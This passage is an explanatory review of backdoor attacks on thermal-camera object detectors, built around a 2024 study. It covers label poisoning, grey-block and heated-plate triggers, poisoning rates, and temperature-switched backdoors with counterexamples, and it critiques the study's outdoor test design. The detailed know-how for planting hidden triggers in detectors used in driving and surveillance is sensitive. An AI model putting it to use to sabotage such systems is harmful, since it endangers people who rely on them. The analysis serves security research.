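# Thermal and infrared markings as backdoor triggers for target detectors

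## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does an infrared camera see?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a marking the attacker chose, called the trigger, and then it makes the error the attacker wanted. Most research on backdoors deals with ordinary colour images, where the trigger may be a sticker or a T-shirt. Thermal cameras form images from heat, and similar models use these images in night driving, surveillance and military reconnaissance. A trigger for such a model must be visible in the thermal image, such as a warmed plate or a panel that looks cold beside the paint around it. Whether such a marking could work depends on both how these models learn and the physics of infrared radiation.

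### How a detector learns, and how poisoning misleads it

A detector is a neural network that draws a box round each object in an image and names its class. In *BadDet* (2022), Chan, Dong and colleagues describe the output for each candidate object as a rectangle, a class such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers train a detector on images already labelled with the correct boxes. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss. After enough adjustments, the network can detect individual trucks that were not in its training set.

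A predicted box counts as correct when it has the right class and overlaps the labelled box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and Chan and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes the results in one number. For each class, it combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects the detector finds) across all confidence levels, then averages over the classes.

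This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, and data poisoning exploits this. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or altering samples. Suppose a firm buys thermal images of vehicles, and someone has tampered with a small share of them so that a bright square appears on each truck's door. To make the detector miss trucks with the square, the attacker removes their boxes from the labels. To make it mistake them for cars, the attacker keeps the boxes but changes the class to "car". In the remaining images, trucks have no square and are labelled correctly. A network trained on the mixture gets its lowest loss by learning to detect ordinary trucks correctly and to miss or misclassify trucks with the square.

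Chan and colleagues write the poisoned image as a blend, α × trigger + (1 − α) × original, where α sets how strongly the trigger covers each pixel. When α is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, the blend is a pasted sticker. They describe triggers that hide the marked object from the detector or change its class, triggers that make the detector report an object where there is none, and triggers in a corner of the image that change the class of every object in it.

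A backdoor can leave traces inside the network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined a backdoored network that read handwritten digits and found filters in its first layer that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. A backdoored network that read traffic signs had no such filters, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

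After planting the rule, the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. Attackers can also plant backdoors without poisoning labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on the weights of a finished model, and "clean-label" attacks, which subtly change the images but leave every label plausible.

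### The same truck with an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch can hide the same truck from a detector that nobody has tampered with. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) printed boards 1.2 metres across for vehicle roofs. They started with an arbitrary coloured pattern, pasted it onto images of vehicles at varied sizes and angles, and ran a detector on them. They repeated this process, adjusting the colours to lower the detector's confidence. The finished pattern exploits quirks the network already had. An attacker using this method needs a detector to optimise the pattern against, but no access to anyone's training data.

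In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the marking first, and training then makes the network respond to it. Gu and colleagues contrasted this with earlier work on adversarial stickers for stop signs. Those stickers had to carry whatever pattern fooled a network that had not been tampered with, while a backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely and so make it less noticeable.

That freedom probably matters more in thermal images than in colour ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvDyn* that fine stripes and grids smear at long range because thermal sensors have low resolution, and that heat spreading from warmed elements blurs the edges of a pattern. An adversarial patch needs its pattern to remain visible, whereas a backdoor trigger could in principle be a plain warm rectangle. But a shape that plain may also appear by accident on an untampered truck, perhaps as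 a hot engine cover, and activate the backdoor when the attacker does not want it. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their digit experiment by putting the trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean image, but an outdoor thermal scene has no such reserved spot.

### Measuring success, from sticky notes to detectors

Two metrics describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of objects with the trigger on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, usually measured for detectors as mean average precision (mAP). The attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, so that a buyer who tests the model on clean images notices nothing.

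*BadNets*, the paper that started this line of research, met both aims. Gu and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign model with three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. With each trigger, the model read more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, but a buyer who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

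In the same paper, when the attack aimed at any wrong label, the backdoored model's accuracy on marked signs fell to 1.3%. The untampered model's accuracy also fell on the marked signs, from 90.0% to 82.0%. Part of a trigger's effect can therefore come from the marking covering part of the object, so a fair test has to show the same marking to an untampered model. Tests of a warm plate that covers part of a vehicle's heat pattern need the same control.

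Gu and colleagues' sign model drew boxes, but they scored it only on the class. In 2022, Chan and colleagues designed the first attacks aimed at detection and tested them on two common detectors, Faster-RCNN and YOLOv3. These attacks are harder to score because a detector can put two boxes on one object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, reran the misclassification attack from *BadDet* on a detector called FCOS and got an attack success rate of 99.45%. Yet the detector still reported the true class for 75.94% of the marked objects, so an attack can count as successful when a truck is labelled both "car" and "truck", even though the detector has still recognised the truck. Dunnett and colleagues also object to using a fall in mAP as evidence that objects have disappeared, because duplicate and misplaced boxes lower mAP as well.

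Papers define attack success rate differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a heated trigger for a thermal detector. They count only cars that the backdoored model finds when the trigger is absent. A disappearance attack succeeds if no box overlaps the car enough with the trigger present. A misclassification attack succeeds if a sufficiently overlapping box is labelled "person", and as written that test would not catch a second box still labelled "car". For their adversarial patch, Long and colleagues define attack success rate as the drop in the number of detected objects divided by the number detected on clean images.

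In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe image classification as by far the most studied target of backdoor attacks. For detectors, they list physical triggers such as T-shirts, flower stickers and exercise balls, but only one attack that works through temperature, by Yin and colleagues. Dunnett and colleagues call detector backdoors relatively unexplored and doubt that poisoned data alone plants them reliably, because older attacks still failed in some cases even when they substantially raised the share of poisoned images. Their own method assumes the attacker controls the training process, which is much more access than being able to add poisoned images to a dataset.

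A trigger's position in the image also affects whether it works. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector with small triggers always in the top-left corner, then tested 144 positions across the image. The average success rate was only about 4%. They addressed this by training with the trigger, a mug, at many positions, sizes and viewing angles. An attacker who wants a marking to work on a moving vehicle faces the same problem with any type of camera.

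### What a thermal camera records

The word "infrared" covers two different kinds of imaging. Near infrared lies just beyond visible red, at wavelengths of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 micrometres, and a near-infrared camera records reflected light much as an ordinary camera does. Thermal infrared has longer wavelengths, and objects emit it because they are warm. Bae, Kim and Ahn (2019), in *IR-Band Conversion of Target and Background Using Surface Temperature Estimation*, make the same distinction for military sensors. They place emitted heat in the mid-wave band (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and the long-wave band (about 8 to 14, though they stop at 12), and reflected light at shorter wavelengths. A marking made to shine in night-vision goggles may therefore not show up at all in a thermal sight.

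The two thermal bands are separate because air transmits almost no infrared between 5 and 7.5 micrometres, according to Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues (2014) in *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*. They also give Wien's law, which states that emission peaks at a wavelength of 0.0029 metres divided by the temperature in kelvin. A door panel at 300 K (27 °C) therefore radiates most strongly near 9.7 micrometres, in the long-wave band, and a part at 700 K near 4.1 micrometres, in the mid-wave band.

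Temperature alone does not fix how bright a surface looks. Its emissivity, written ε, is the fraction (from 0 to 1) of an ideal radiator's heat radiation that it gives off at the same temperature. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and a good absorber at any wavelength is an equally good emitter, so a surface with emissivity ε reflects the fraction 1 − ε. The radiation that reaches a nearby camera is then roughly

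W ≈ εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface, Tₛ that of the surroundings it reflects (both in kelvin), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Usamentiaga and colleagues' full version adds terms for the air in between. The fourth power strictly applies to all wavelengths together, while a camera records only a slice of them, but the approximation is good: for a camera working between 8 and 13 micrometres, Yin and colleagues use an exponent of 3.9889.

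Emissivity varies widely between materials. Bae and colleagues give values of about 0.9 for non-metals in the long-wave band and 0.1 to 0.2 for metals across the two thermal bands. *Experimental Measurement of Emissivity of Polished Steel Strips* reports averages between 0.083 and 0.114 for rolled strip, depending on the type of steel. Typical paint has an emissivity of around 0.9, and *Application of infrared thermography for estimating residual stress in ground anchors* reports 0.98 for a matte paint.

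Emissivity (ε) strongly affects the temperature a thermal camera reports. Suppose a painted panel (ε = 0.9) and a bare steel one (ε = 0.1) are both at 27 °C and reflect a clear sky that radiates as if it were at −23 °C. The paint emits and reflects a total of about 435 watts per square metre, and the steel about 245. A camera that treated both as ideal radiators would read 23 °C for the paint and −17 °C for the steel. These readings are called apparent temperatures because the camera infers them from all the radiation it receives, including reflections. Warming both panels by 10 degrees raises the paint's apparent temperature by about 9 degrees and the steel's by less than 2.

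If the panels instead reflect a wall that is also at 27 °C, the two terms add up to σT⁴ whatever ε is, and the paint and steel look the same to the camera. Differences in emissivity therefore create contrast only where the surface and its reflected surroundings differ in temperature. *MEC-Patch* (2026), a study of patches for combined visible and infrared detectors, assumes that a surface's own emission dominates in typical driving conditions, when objects are warmer than their environment. That is reasonable for a warm car but much less so for bare metal under a cold sky, where reflection makes up four-fifths of the signal in the example above.

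The formula also explains why a printed colour pattern mostly vanishes in a thermal image. Red and blue inks reflect visible light differently, but if both have a thermal emissivity near 0.9 and are at the same temperature, they emit the same radiation. A thermal image has a single grey channel, and Yin and colleagues found that triggers designed around colour lost their intricate detail in it. Conversely, surfaces that look alike can differ in the infrared. *On the Measurements and Discrepancies Between Declared and Actual Thermal Performance* gives the example of a thin transparent polymer film on aluminium, which may hardly change how shiny the metal looks while greatly reducing its ability to reflect heat radiation.

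In sunlight, however, printed colours can show up in thermal images. Long and colleagues photographed printed foam boards with both kinds of camera and found that black appeared warmer than white, and green warmer than red. Dark ink absorbs more sunlight and heats up. Their equation for the surface temperature is (αG/εσ + Tₐ⁴)^¼, where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs (here about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white), G is the strength of the sunlight and Tₐ is the air temperature. The equation overestimates the temperatures because it omits the heat that moving air carries away, but the order of the colours should hold. Long and colleagues argue that the effect persists under cloud. At night G is zero, so the equation gives every colour the temperature of the air.

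The designer of a thermal trigger can control only its temperature, emissivity, shape and placement. Temperature and emissivity can be controlled separately, and Chen and colleagues built a patch on the principle that a device can change its emissivity without getting warmer or cooler. Passive materials keep sharper edges than heaters do, but they offer only a few fixed levels of brightness. With either method, the detector receives only shades of grey. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) treats the camera and its processing as one function in which more radiation gives a higher grey value. This ordering is reliable within an image, but automatic gain control stretches each scene's range of signal over 256 grey levels, so the same plate at the same temperature can appear lighter in one scene than in another.

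## Can a warm or cold patch plant a backdoor in a thermal detector?

The simplest marking in a thermal image is a rectangle of a single grey level, lighter than its surroundings if it is warm and darker if it is cold. Yin and colleagues tested whether a detector would learn a backdoor from such a rectangle. They did most of this work digitally, pasting rectangles into existing thermal images, and only afterwards took a heated plate outdoors. The digital results show what a detector can learn from a grey block, but not whether a real plate would look like one.

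### What the attacker changes

Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter part of the training data but cannot influence the training process. Someone who sells, hosts or labels thermal images would have this access.

In the object-affecting attack, the attacker pastes a block onto a car, then changes the car's label to "person" or deletes it. By default, the block's sides were a fifth as long as those of the car's bounding box, so it covered 4% of the box. It sat in the centre and had a grey level of 192 out of 255. The default poisoning rate was 20%. Abbasi and colleagues call such attacks "dirty-label" because the poisoned images carry wrong labels. A careful reviewer could in principle notice a car with no box round it.

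The block's position is fixed relative to the car, and cars appear all over the frame, so the detector sees the trigger in many parts of the image during training. This attack therefore probably avoids the problem that Liu and colleagues found in *DETOUR*, where a trigger learned in one corner rarely worked elsewhere.

In the range-affecting attack, the attacker places one block in the scene and edits the labels of all the cars within a set distance of it, without having to touch the cars. The default radius is 150 pixels, and a circle of that size covers about a fifth of a 640 × 512 image, a common size for thermal cameras. Because the radius is set in pixels, it might span a few metres of road close to the camera and a whole car park further off, so which cars the trigger affects would depend on where the camera stands.

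### Why deleting a label hides a car

YOLOv5, one of the three detectors in the study, lays grids of 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 cells over each image and predicts three boxes in every cell. That makes 25,200 boxes, nearly all of them empty. Each box therefore gets a confidence value, f, as well as coordinates and class scores, and the detector discards boxes whose confidence is low. Yin and colleagues give the confidence loss, which for a single box is

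−c ln f − (1 − c) ln(1 − f)

where c is 1 if the labels place an object there and 0 if they do not.

If the network detects a car with a confidence of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, while the label is in place. When the attacker deletes the label, c becomes 0 and the loss for the same prediction rises to −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training reduces this loss by lowering the confidence; at a confidence of 0.1, the loss is back to about 0.1. The class and box-position terms of the loss normally apply only to boxes matched with a labelled object, so they no longer apply to this car. The network learns to treat the car and the block together as background.

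Relabelling changes the target class scores instead. A car relabelled as a person keeps its box and confidence target, but its target score for "car" falls to 0 and its target score for "person" rises to 1.

Unmarked cars keep their correct labels, so the network can fit all the data only if it can distinguish marked cars from unmarked ones. Suppose it can't, because the block is tiny or nearly the same grey level as the car, and a fifth of the cars have had their labels removed. If the network gives every car the same confidence f, the average loss is −0.8 ln f − 0.2 ln(1 − f), which is lowest at f = 0.8. Confidence then falls for all cars, marked or not, and the attack starts to damage the clean accuracy that the attacker needs to preserve.

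### How much poison, and how large a block

Yin and colleagues used two sets of road scenes. One is the thermal part of FLIR v2, a driving dataset with 13,460 images, and the other has 7,521 far-infrared (thermal) images. They consider the FLIR images harder because the scenes vary more and contain more objects and classes.

The object-affecting attack needed few poisoned images. Its success rate was 52.83% with 1% of the training images poisoned, 85.33% with 2%, 92.50% with 5%, and about 97% from 10% upwards. One per cent of the FLIR set is at most 135 images, so the success rate rose most steeply within the first few hundred poisoned images. In a colour-image experiment, Chan and colleagues tried to make sheep disappear from photographs, where sheep are rare, and poisoned only 1% of the images. Their success rate was 37.2%. Yin and colleagues did not vary the poisoning rate in the range-affecting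 attack, because the radius already limits how many cars the attacker can relabel.

The success rate stayed between 97.05% and 98.09% as the block grew from 1% to 16% of the area of the car's box, but clean accuracy depended heavily on the block's size. Average precision on clean images fell by 0.6 points for people and 0.9 points for cars with the largest block, and by 36.0 and 19.6 points with the smallest. For comparison, a backdoored model that Yin and colleagues later used to test defences scored 78.3% for people and 81.7% for cars on clean images, so a buyer would surely notice a loss of 20 or 30 points.

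The smallest block has sides a tenth as long as those of the box. On a distant car 30 pixels wide, that is 3 pixels, and the network probably cannot distinguish so small a block from ordinary detail. If these runs relabelled cars as people, as seems likely, that would also explain why accuracy fell more for people, because each unmarked car that the detector calls a person counts as a false alarm for that class. The 98.09% success rate at this size is misleading because it covers only cars that the backdoored model finds when the trigger is absent, which excludes the cars it has already lost on clean images.

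Grey level had a similar effect. Yin and colleagues trained models on blocks at six grey levels, from 0 to 255, and used a fitted relationship between temperature and pixel value so that a heater could reproduce the block later. Nearly every image in the two datasets runs from black at its coldest point to white at its hottest, and clean accuracy was lower when the block was near the middle of that range. They attribute this to the low contrast between a mid-grey block and the object behind it. If contrast is what matters, a cold-looking block should plant a backdoor about as well as a warm one, at least when the block is added digitally.

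Moving the block from the centre of the car towards the upper-left corner of its box changed the success rate by about a point. Clean accuracy fell least with the block partway out, by about 3 points for people and 2 for cars, and most with the block just outside the box, by 11.3 and 5.2 points. A real plate would rarely sit exactly where the training blocks did, so Yin and colleagues also tested models on positions not used in their training. Some positions transferred better than others.

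For the default settings, Yin and colleagues report clean accuracy losses of 5.6 points for people and 3.4 for cars in one set of runs, and 0.1 and 0.9 points in another. A gap of three or four points between two positions may therefore be variation between runs, but the collapse with tiny blocks is much too large to explain that way.

Yin and colleagues also don't report how many objects an untampered detector misses when their triggers are present. Chan and colleagues tested this by pasting their colour triggers into images and running untampered detectors on them. Fewer than 5% of the objects went undetected, which showed that the triggers were not simply covering the objects up. A block over 4% of a car would probably hide few cars by itself, but a bright or dark patch over 16% of one might hide more.

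In the range-affecting attack, the block was a strip 6 pixels wide. A strip 100 pixels tall had a success rate of 96.55% and lowered clean accuracy by about a point. At 10 pixels tall, the success rate was 91.46%, and average precision fell by 19.9 points for people and 6.8 for cars. Yin and colleagues point out that a short strip touches fewer of the detector's grid cells, which makes the link between strip and labels harder to learn.

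A small radius also left few cars to relabel and lowered the success rate, while a radius of 250 pixels worsened both the attack and clean accuracy. Cars near the edge of the circle responded less reliably, so Yin and colleagues tested within a smaller radius than they had used in training. This is reasonable, but it means the score excludes the cars near the edge, which were the hardest cases.

### Why the type of detector matters

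The attacks were weaker on Faster R-CNN, with success rates of 90.01% and 84.30% on the FLIR images. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 predict all their boxes in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Yin and colleagues suggest that these regions, which come in several sizes, interfere with how the network picks up the trigger. For example, one region may contain the whole car with its block, and another only the bonnet.

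When the attacker deletes labels, another plausible cause is how much of each image the detector trains on. Faster R-CNN usually trains on a sample of a few hundred regions per image, and the sample may miss an unlabelled car, which is treated as background. YOLO's confidence loss covers every box in the image, so it always includes the unlabelled car. Yin and colleagues also trained YOLOv5 for 300 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16 images, and Faster R-CNN for 200 epochs in batches of 8, with part of the network frozen for the first 50. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training schedule.

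The differences between detectors can be far larger in colour images. Dunnett and colleagues deleted the labels of marked traffic signs and got a success rate of 65% on YOLOv5, 4% on Faster R-CNN and 94% on DINO, a transformer-based detector. When they put the trigger at random positions on the signs, the rate on YOLOv5 dropped to 17%.

But Faster R-CNN is sometimes the easier target. When Chan and colleagues made people disappear from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, their success rate was 80.0% on Faster R-CNN and 57.4% on YOLOv3. Trigger size may be part of the explanation. Chan and colleagues used triggers 29 pixels square, whatever the size of the object. Dunnett and colleagues scaled theirs to a tenth of the object's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24, close to the size at which the thermal detectors lost their clean accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues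 also tried to hide signs of any class, which is probably harder to learn than hiding only people or only cars.

An attacker who poisons a public dataset does not know which detector its users will train. A result on YOLOv5 is weak evidence of how a different detector would behave, and Yin and colleagues tested no transformer-based detectors.

The type of detector also affects how far to trust the misclassification figures. When Dunnett and colleagues relabelled traffic signs with the method from *BadDet*, YOLOv5 still reported the true class for 3% of the marked signs, while Faster R-CNN did so for 86%. Yin and colleagues' misclassification success rates don't account for a second box that gives the true class. Their YOLOv5 rates of about 97% are probably close to the truth, but a similar count on Faster R-CNN could include many cars that the detector still recognises. Disappearance results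 don't have this problem.

### The comparison with colour triggers

Yin and colleagues also tested the triggers and attacks from *BadDet* on thermal images, at their own default poisoning rate. The table gives the success rates and the change in clean average precision for cars, in points.

| Attack | Colour trigger: success | Colour trigger: clean accuracy | Grey block: success | Grey block: clean accuracy |
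|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the marked car | 29.72% | −1.8 | 97.09% | −0.9 |
| Delete the marked car's label | 45.35% | −0.9 | 98.54% | −5.0 |
| Relabel all cars in range | 12.65% | −51.0 | 97.44% | −0.9 |
| Delete all labels in range | 1.47% | −54.5 | 95.66% | −0.6 |

The two range comparisons are weak evidence about the triggers because the radius differed. With the grey block, the labels changed only for cars within 150 pixels. For the colour trigger, Yin and colleagues set the range to the whole image, in line with the global attack in *BadDet*. A small pattern in one corner has little influence on how a detector classifies a car on the far side of the frame. The network then cannot tell poisoned cars from clean ones, although their labels differ, and its confidence falls for both. The loss of more than 50 points for cars is consistent with this explanation. The grey block also did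 worse when its radius grew to 250 pixels, so a fair test would give both triggers the same radius.

Comparing only attacks on single cars is fairer, and the gap is still wide. But the colour attacks were far from perfect even on colour images. Across two detectors and several datasets, Chan and colleagues had success rates of 59% to 88% for relabelling and 55% to 80% for disappearance. The fall to 45.35% in thermal images is therefore modest for disappearance and much steeper for relabelling.

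Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to colour triggers not working effectively in thermal images, but that may not be the full explanation. The main trigger in *BadDet* was a chessboard, whose light and dark squares survive conversion to grey. Chan and colleagues also blended it into the image at half strength, kept it at a fixed size and put it in the top-left corner of the object's box. The grey block was opaque, scaled with the car and was placed in the middle. If Yin and colleagues kept the original *BadDet* settings, any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Testing an opaque grey chessboard with the same size and position as the block would show how much the pattern itself matters, but nobody seems to have done this.

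### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these experiments by another group, and no second attack of this kind on a detector that uses only thermal images. Related work covers other sensors and tasks. *MOBA* (2025) attacks a detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The trigger is a coated plate on a car's rear window, and the disappearance attack deletes the car's label, as in the thermal case. But LiDAR records reflections of its own light, so a successful attack on it doesn't show whether a warm or cold patch would work.

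The closest successor is *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, in which Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a network that classifies each pixel using a colour image and a thermal image of the same scene. Their trigger combines an optimised texture in the colour image with a black-and-white checkerboard in the thermal image. They kept the thermal pattern simple because a more complex one would be hard to produce with simple heating devices or cooling materials, but they report no physical test.

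The attack's success rate is measured here as the share of the marked object's pixels that the network assigns to the wrong class. On FMB, a dataset of 1,500 street scenes, it was 68.53% at 1% poisoning and 86.58% at 5%, and barely rose after that. An untampered network misclassified 8.96% of those pixels, a control that the thermal detector study lacked. Clean accuracy fell by between 4 and 5 points. With enough poisoned data, the pattern did not need to be optimised. On the other dataset, a stock cartoon picture reached 88.91% at 10% poisoning, against 86.02% for the optimised pair, which fits the finding that a plain grey block is enough.

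It is weak support, though, because the network also received the trigger in colour. When Jiao and colleagues made one half of the trigger more transparent than the other, they found that the colour texture accounted for most of the trigger's effect.

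## Can temperature switch the backdoor on and off, and did it work outdoors?

Unlike a sticker, a heated plate changes grey level in a thermal image when someone adjusts its heater. Yin and colleagues tried to use this to switch a backdoor on and off. They wanted a detector that would miss or mislabel a car when the plate was within one temperature range and detect the car correctly at any other temperature. Such a backdoor should also go off by accident less often, because something like a warm engine cover would need the right temperature as well as roughly the right shape.

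### Training the detector to ignore the wrong temperatures

The researchers began with digital blocks in four ranges of grey level, from 0–63 for the coldest-looking to 192–255 for the hottest. Poisoning the data with blocks from one range was not enough to limit the backdoor to that range. The resulting model also responded to blocks outside it more than half the time.

This is expected given the loss function. If every tampered car carries a block between 192 and 255, the network can fit the labels by learning either that a car with a bright block is background or that a car with any plain block is. The training data contain no cars with darker blocks, so both rules give the same loss and training does not favour the narrower one.

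Yin and colleagues therefore added counterexamples, which were correctly labeled images of cars with blocks outside the chosen temperature range. Images with in-range blocks and tampered labels made up 15% of the data, and counterexamples made up another 5%. For FLIR, that is at most about 2,000 tampered images and 670 counterexamples.

When the attacker deletes labels, ignoring grey level increases the network's loss. Three-quarters of the cars with blocks then have no label, and one-quarter do. A network that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by giving all these cars a confidence of 0.25, for an average confidence loss of about 0.56. A network that separates them by grey level can bring the loss close to zero.

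The proportions also suggest that the switch will be unreliable near the boundary of the chosen range. If the counterexamples are spread evenly over the other three ranges, each grey level outside the chosen range gets only a ninth as many training images as each level inside it. If the boundary lies between 190 and 194 and the network cannot distinguish blocks at those two levels, its best confidence for both is 0.1, and both cars disappear. Near the boundary, the backdoor will therefore probably activate by mistake more often than it fails to activate.

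The digital results are consistent with this. One model, trained to make cars disappear when the block's grey level was between 192 and 255, succeeded on 95.41% of cars with such a block. But for the upper-middle range, blocks outside the range still activated the backdoor about 20% of the time. If the test blocks were spread evenly over the other 192 grey levels, and all the errors lay right next to the range, 20% would correspond to a margin of about 19 levels on each side, or a little over 2°C in a scene that runs from 20°C to 50°C. This crude estimate suggests that the backdoor has no sharp temperature cutoff.

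In the range-affecting attack, where one trigger affects all the cars around it, temperature instead sets the radius of the effect. Yin and colleagues show digital examples in which a black strip affects cars within 80 pixels and a white strip affects cars within 160. The larger circle has four times the area and covers about a quarter of a 640 × 512 image. This version may need no separate counterexamples, because cars between 80 and 160 pixels from a black strip already keep their correct labels.

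### Selectivity makes the trigger more fragile

Outdoors, a plate's temperature drifts with wind, sun and the state of its battery. Yin and colleagues tested how much drift a backdoor trained without counterexamples could tolerate. They tested six models, each trained on blocks of a different grey level, on all six levels. Some levels transferred better than others, and the team suggests that an attacker could choose one that transfers well.

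An ordinary backdoor's response to the wrong temperatures is thus a weakness only if the attacker wants to turn the backdoor on and off by changing the temperature. It helps an attacker who wants a plate to work all afternoon, because the plate may still activate the backdoor after warming or cooling by several degrees. The counterexamples remove much of that tolerance. A model trained to respond only between 192 and 255 should stop responding once the plate drifts well below 192, even if the attacker wants it to keep working. The high success rates for selective triggers and the evidence of tolerance to drift come from different models, and no experiment shows both in one model.

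### A heated signboard in a car park

For the outdoor tests, Yin and colleagues used an electric heater with a signboard, which cost less than 5 US dollars. They filmed it with one model of thermal camera, the HTI-301, and report average board temperatures of 26.6°C and 36.8°C. The two attacks had different set-ups.

| | Object-affecting attack | Range-affecting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Parking lot | Parking lot and traffic intersection |
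| Air temperature | 32°C | 30°C |
| Camera | On a moving vehicle | Fixed at the roadside |
| Board | Next to randomly selected cars | Fixed location and viewing angle |
| Clean images | 788 | 800 |
| Images with the trigger | 472 | 488 |

The attacks succeeded about 94 to 98% of the time when the board was in the chosen temperature range, and 5 to 9% of the time when it was not. These are the only published measurements of a physical thermal trigger for a backdoored detector.

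The out-of-range result is probably the most informative part of the experiment because it acts as a control. If the board had simply been covering up the cars, or if the model had been responding only to the board's shape, the cars should have been hidden at the wrong temperature too. Something that differed between the two temperature settings changed the model's output, and the board's grey level is the obvious candidate.

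The two outdoor settings were far apart, though. Yin and colleagues found that grey level rises roughly linearly with the fourth power of temperature, so in a scene that runs from 20°C to 50°C, a board at 26.6°C would have a grey level of about 50, and one at 36.8°C about 134. The lower-middle range from the digital tests lies entirely between them. Yin and colleagues report no intermediate temperature, so the outdoor results don't show where the backdoor switches, or whether it does so over one degree or eight. Distinguishing two settings 10 degrees apart is also easier than the digital task, in which blocks could fall just outside the range.

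The lower setting is also odd, because a heater cannot cool a board below air temperature. The figure may be an apparent temperature that includes reflections. For example, an unheated board with an emissivity of 0.75 might be at 32°C, facing half towards ground at the same temperature and half towards a clear sky that radiates as if it were at −23°C. A camera that treated the board as an ideal radiator would read 26.6°C. The emissivity is a guess chosen to fit, but the example shows how the "off" setting could depend on the sky as well as the heater.

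If the settings were apparent temperatures, one was below air temperature and the other above it. The detector might then have needed only to tell a board that looked cooler than its surroundings from one that looked warmer. This depends on what was behind the board, because sunlit asphalt and car bodies can be much hotter than the air.

The real board was also positioned differently from the digital block. It stood next to the car, while the digital block sat in the middle of the car by default. A digital block just outside the car's box had worked about as well, but it reduced clean accuracy more.

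### How different were the test frames from the training frames?

All the images came from videos of the same few scenes. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 472 images contain much less information than 472 separate encounters with a car. The frames were probably not consecutive, but they still show one set of cars under one set of conditions.

How much the success rates prove depends most on whether the models had already seen near-copies of the test frames during training. Yin and colleagues report splitting the clean images nine to one between training and test, but they give no split for the images with the trigger. If the models learned the backdoor only from digital blocks, and every image of the real board was kept for testing, the results would be strong evidence that a grey rectangle can stand in for a heated object. If the images of the board were split at random,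 nearly every test image could have a matching training image recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later.

In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) showed how large this effect can be in ordinary detectors, using 6,285 colour images of roads recorded in seven sequences. A detector trained on five sequences and tested on the other two had a mean average precision of 0.486. They then replaced some of the training images with copies of a random tenth of the test images, keeping the training set the same size, and repeated the experiment ten times. The average score rose to 0.595. With all the test images copied, it reached 0.835.

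The copied images alone can hardly account for that first jump. If the detector had scored a perfect 1.0 on the copied tenth and still 0.486 on the rest, a simple weighted average would be only 0.537. Mean average precision doesn't combine exactly this way, but most of the extra gain probably came from the uncopied test images. These came from the same sequences as the copied ones, so they showed similar roads, light and traffic. Randomly splitting one video into training and test images would help a detector at least as much.

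Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found the same problem in standard image collections. They searched seven datasets for images shared between training and test sets and concluded that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. This usually inflated scores, but it lowered them when the same image had different labels in training and testing.

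That exception matters for the parking-lot test. Yin and colleagues drove the same route with and without the triggers, so the same parked car could appear with its original label in one video and an altered label in the other. This is a good design because memorising the car would not be enough to get both right. The model would need some cue to distinguish the videos, such as the board.

The board may not be the only difference between the two drives. Between drives, the asphalt warms or cools, other cars leave, and the camera may stretch the grey levels differently. A network trained on frames from both drives could use any of these differences. The same problem affects the two temperature settings if each had its own recording. Reversing the order of the recordings, or alternating the settings several times, would have helped separate the board's effect from the effect of recording time.

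A network that had seen a particular car whose label had been removed could learn to ignore that car in that video. Choosing the cars at random gives only some protection against this, because unmarked cars in the same frames should still be detected. A test on cars and streets absent from the training data would rule out this kind of memorization.

### Did the detector learn distance or position?

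The range-affecting attack is meant to make the detector ignore or mislabel cars near the board. Yin and colleagues fixed the camera at the roadside and the board at one location and viewing angle, so every car within, say, 150 pixels of the board was also in the same part of the image.

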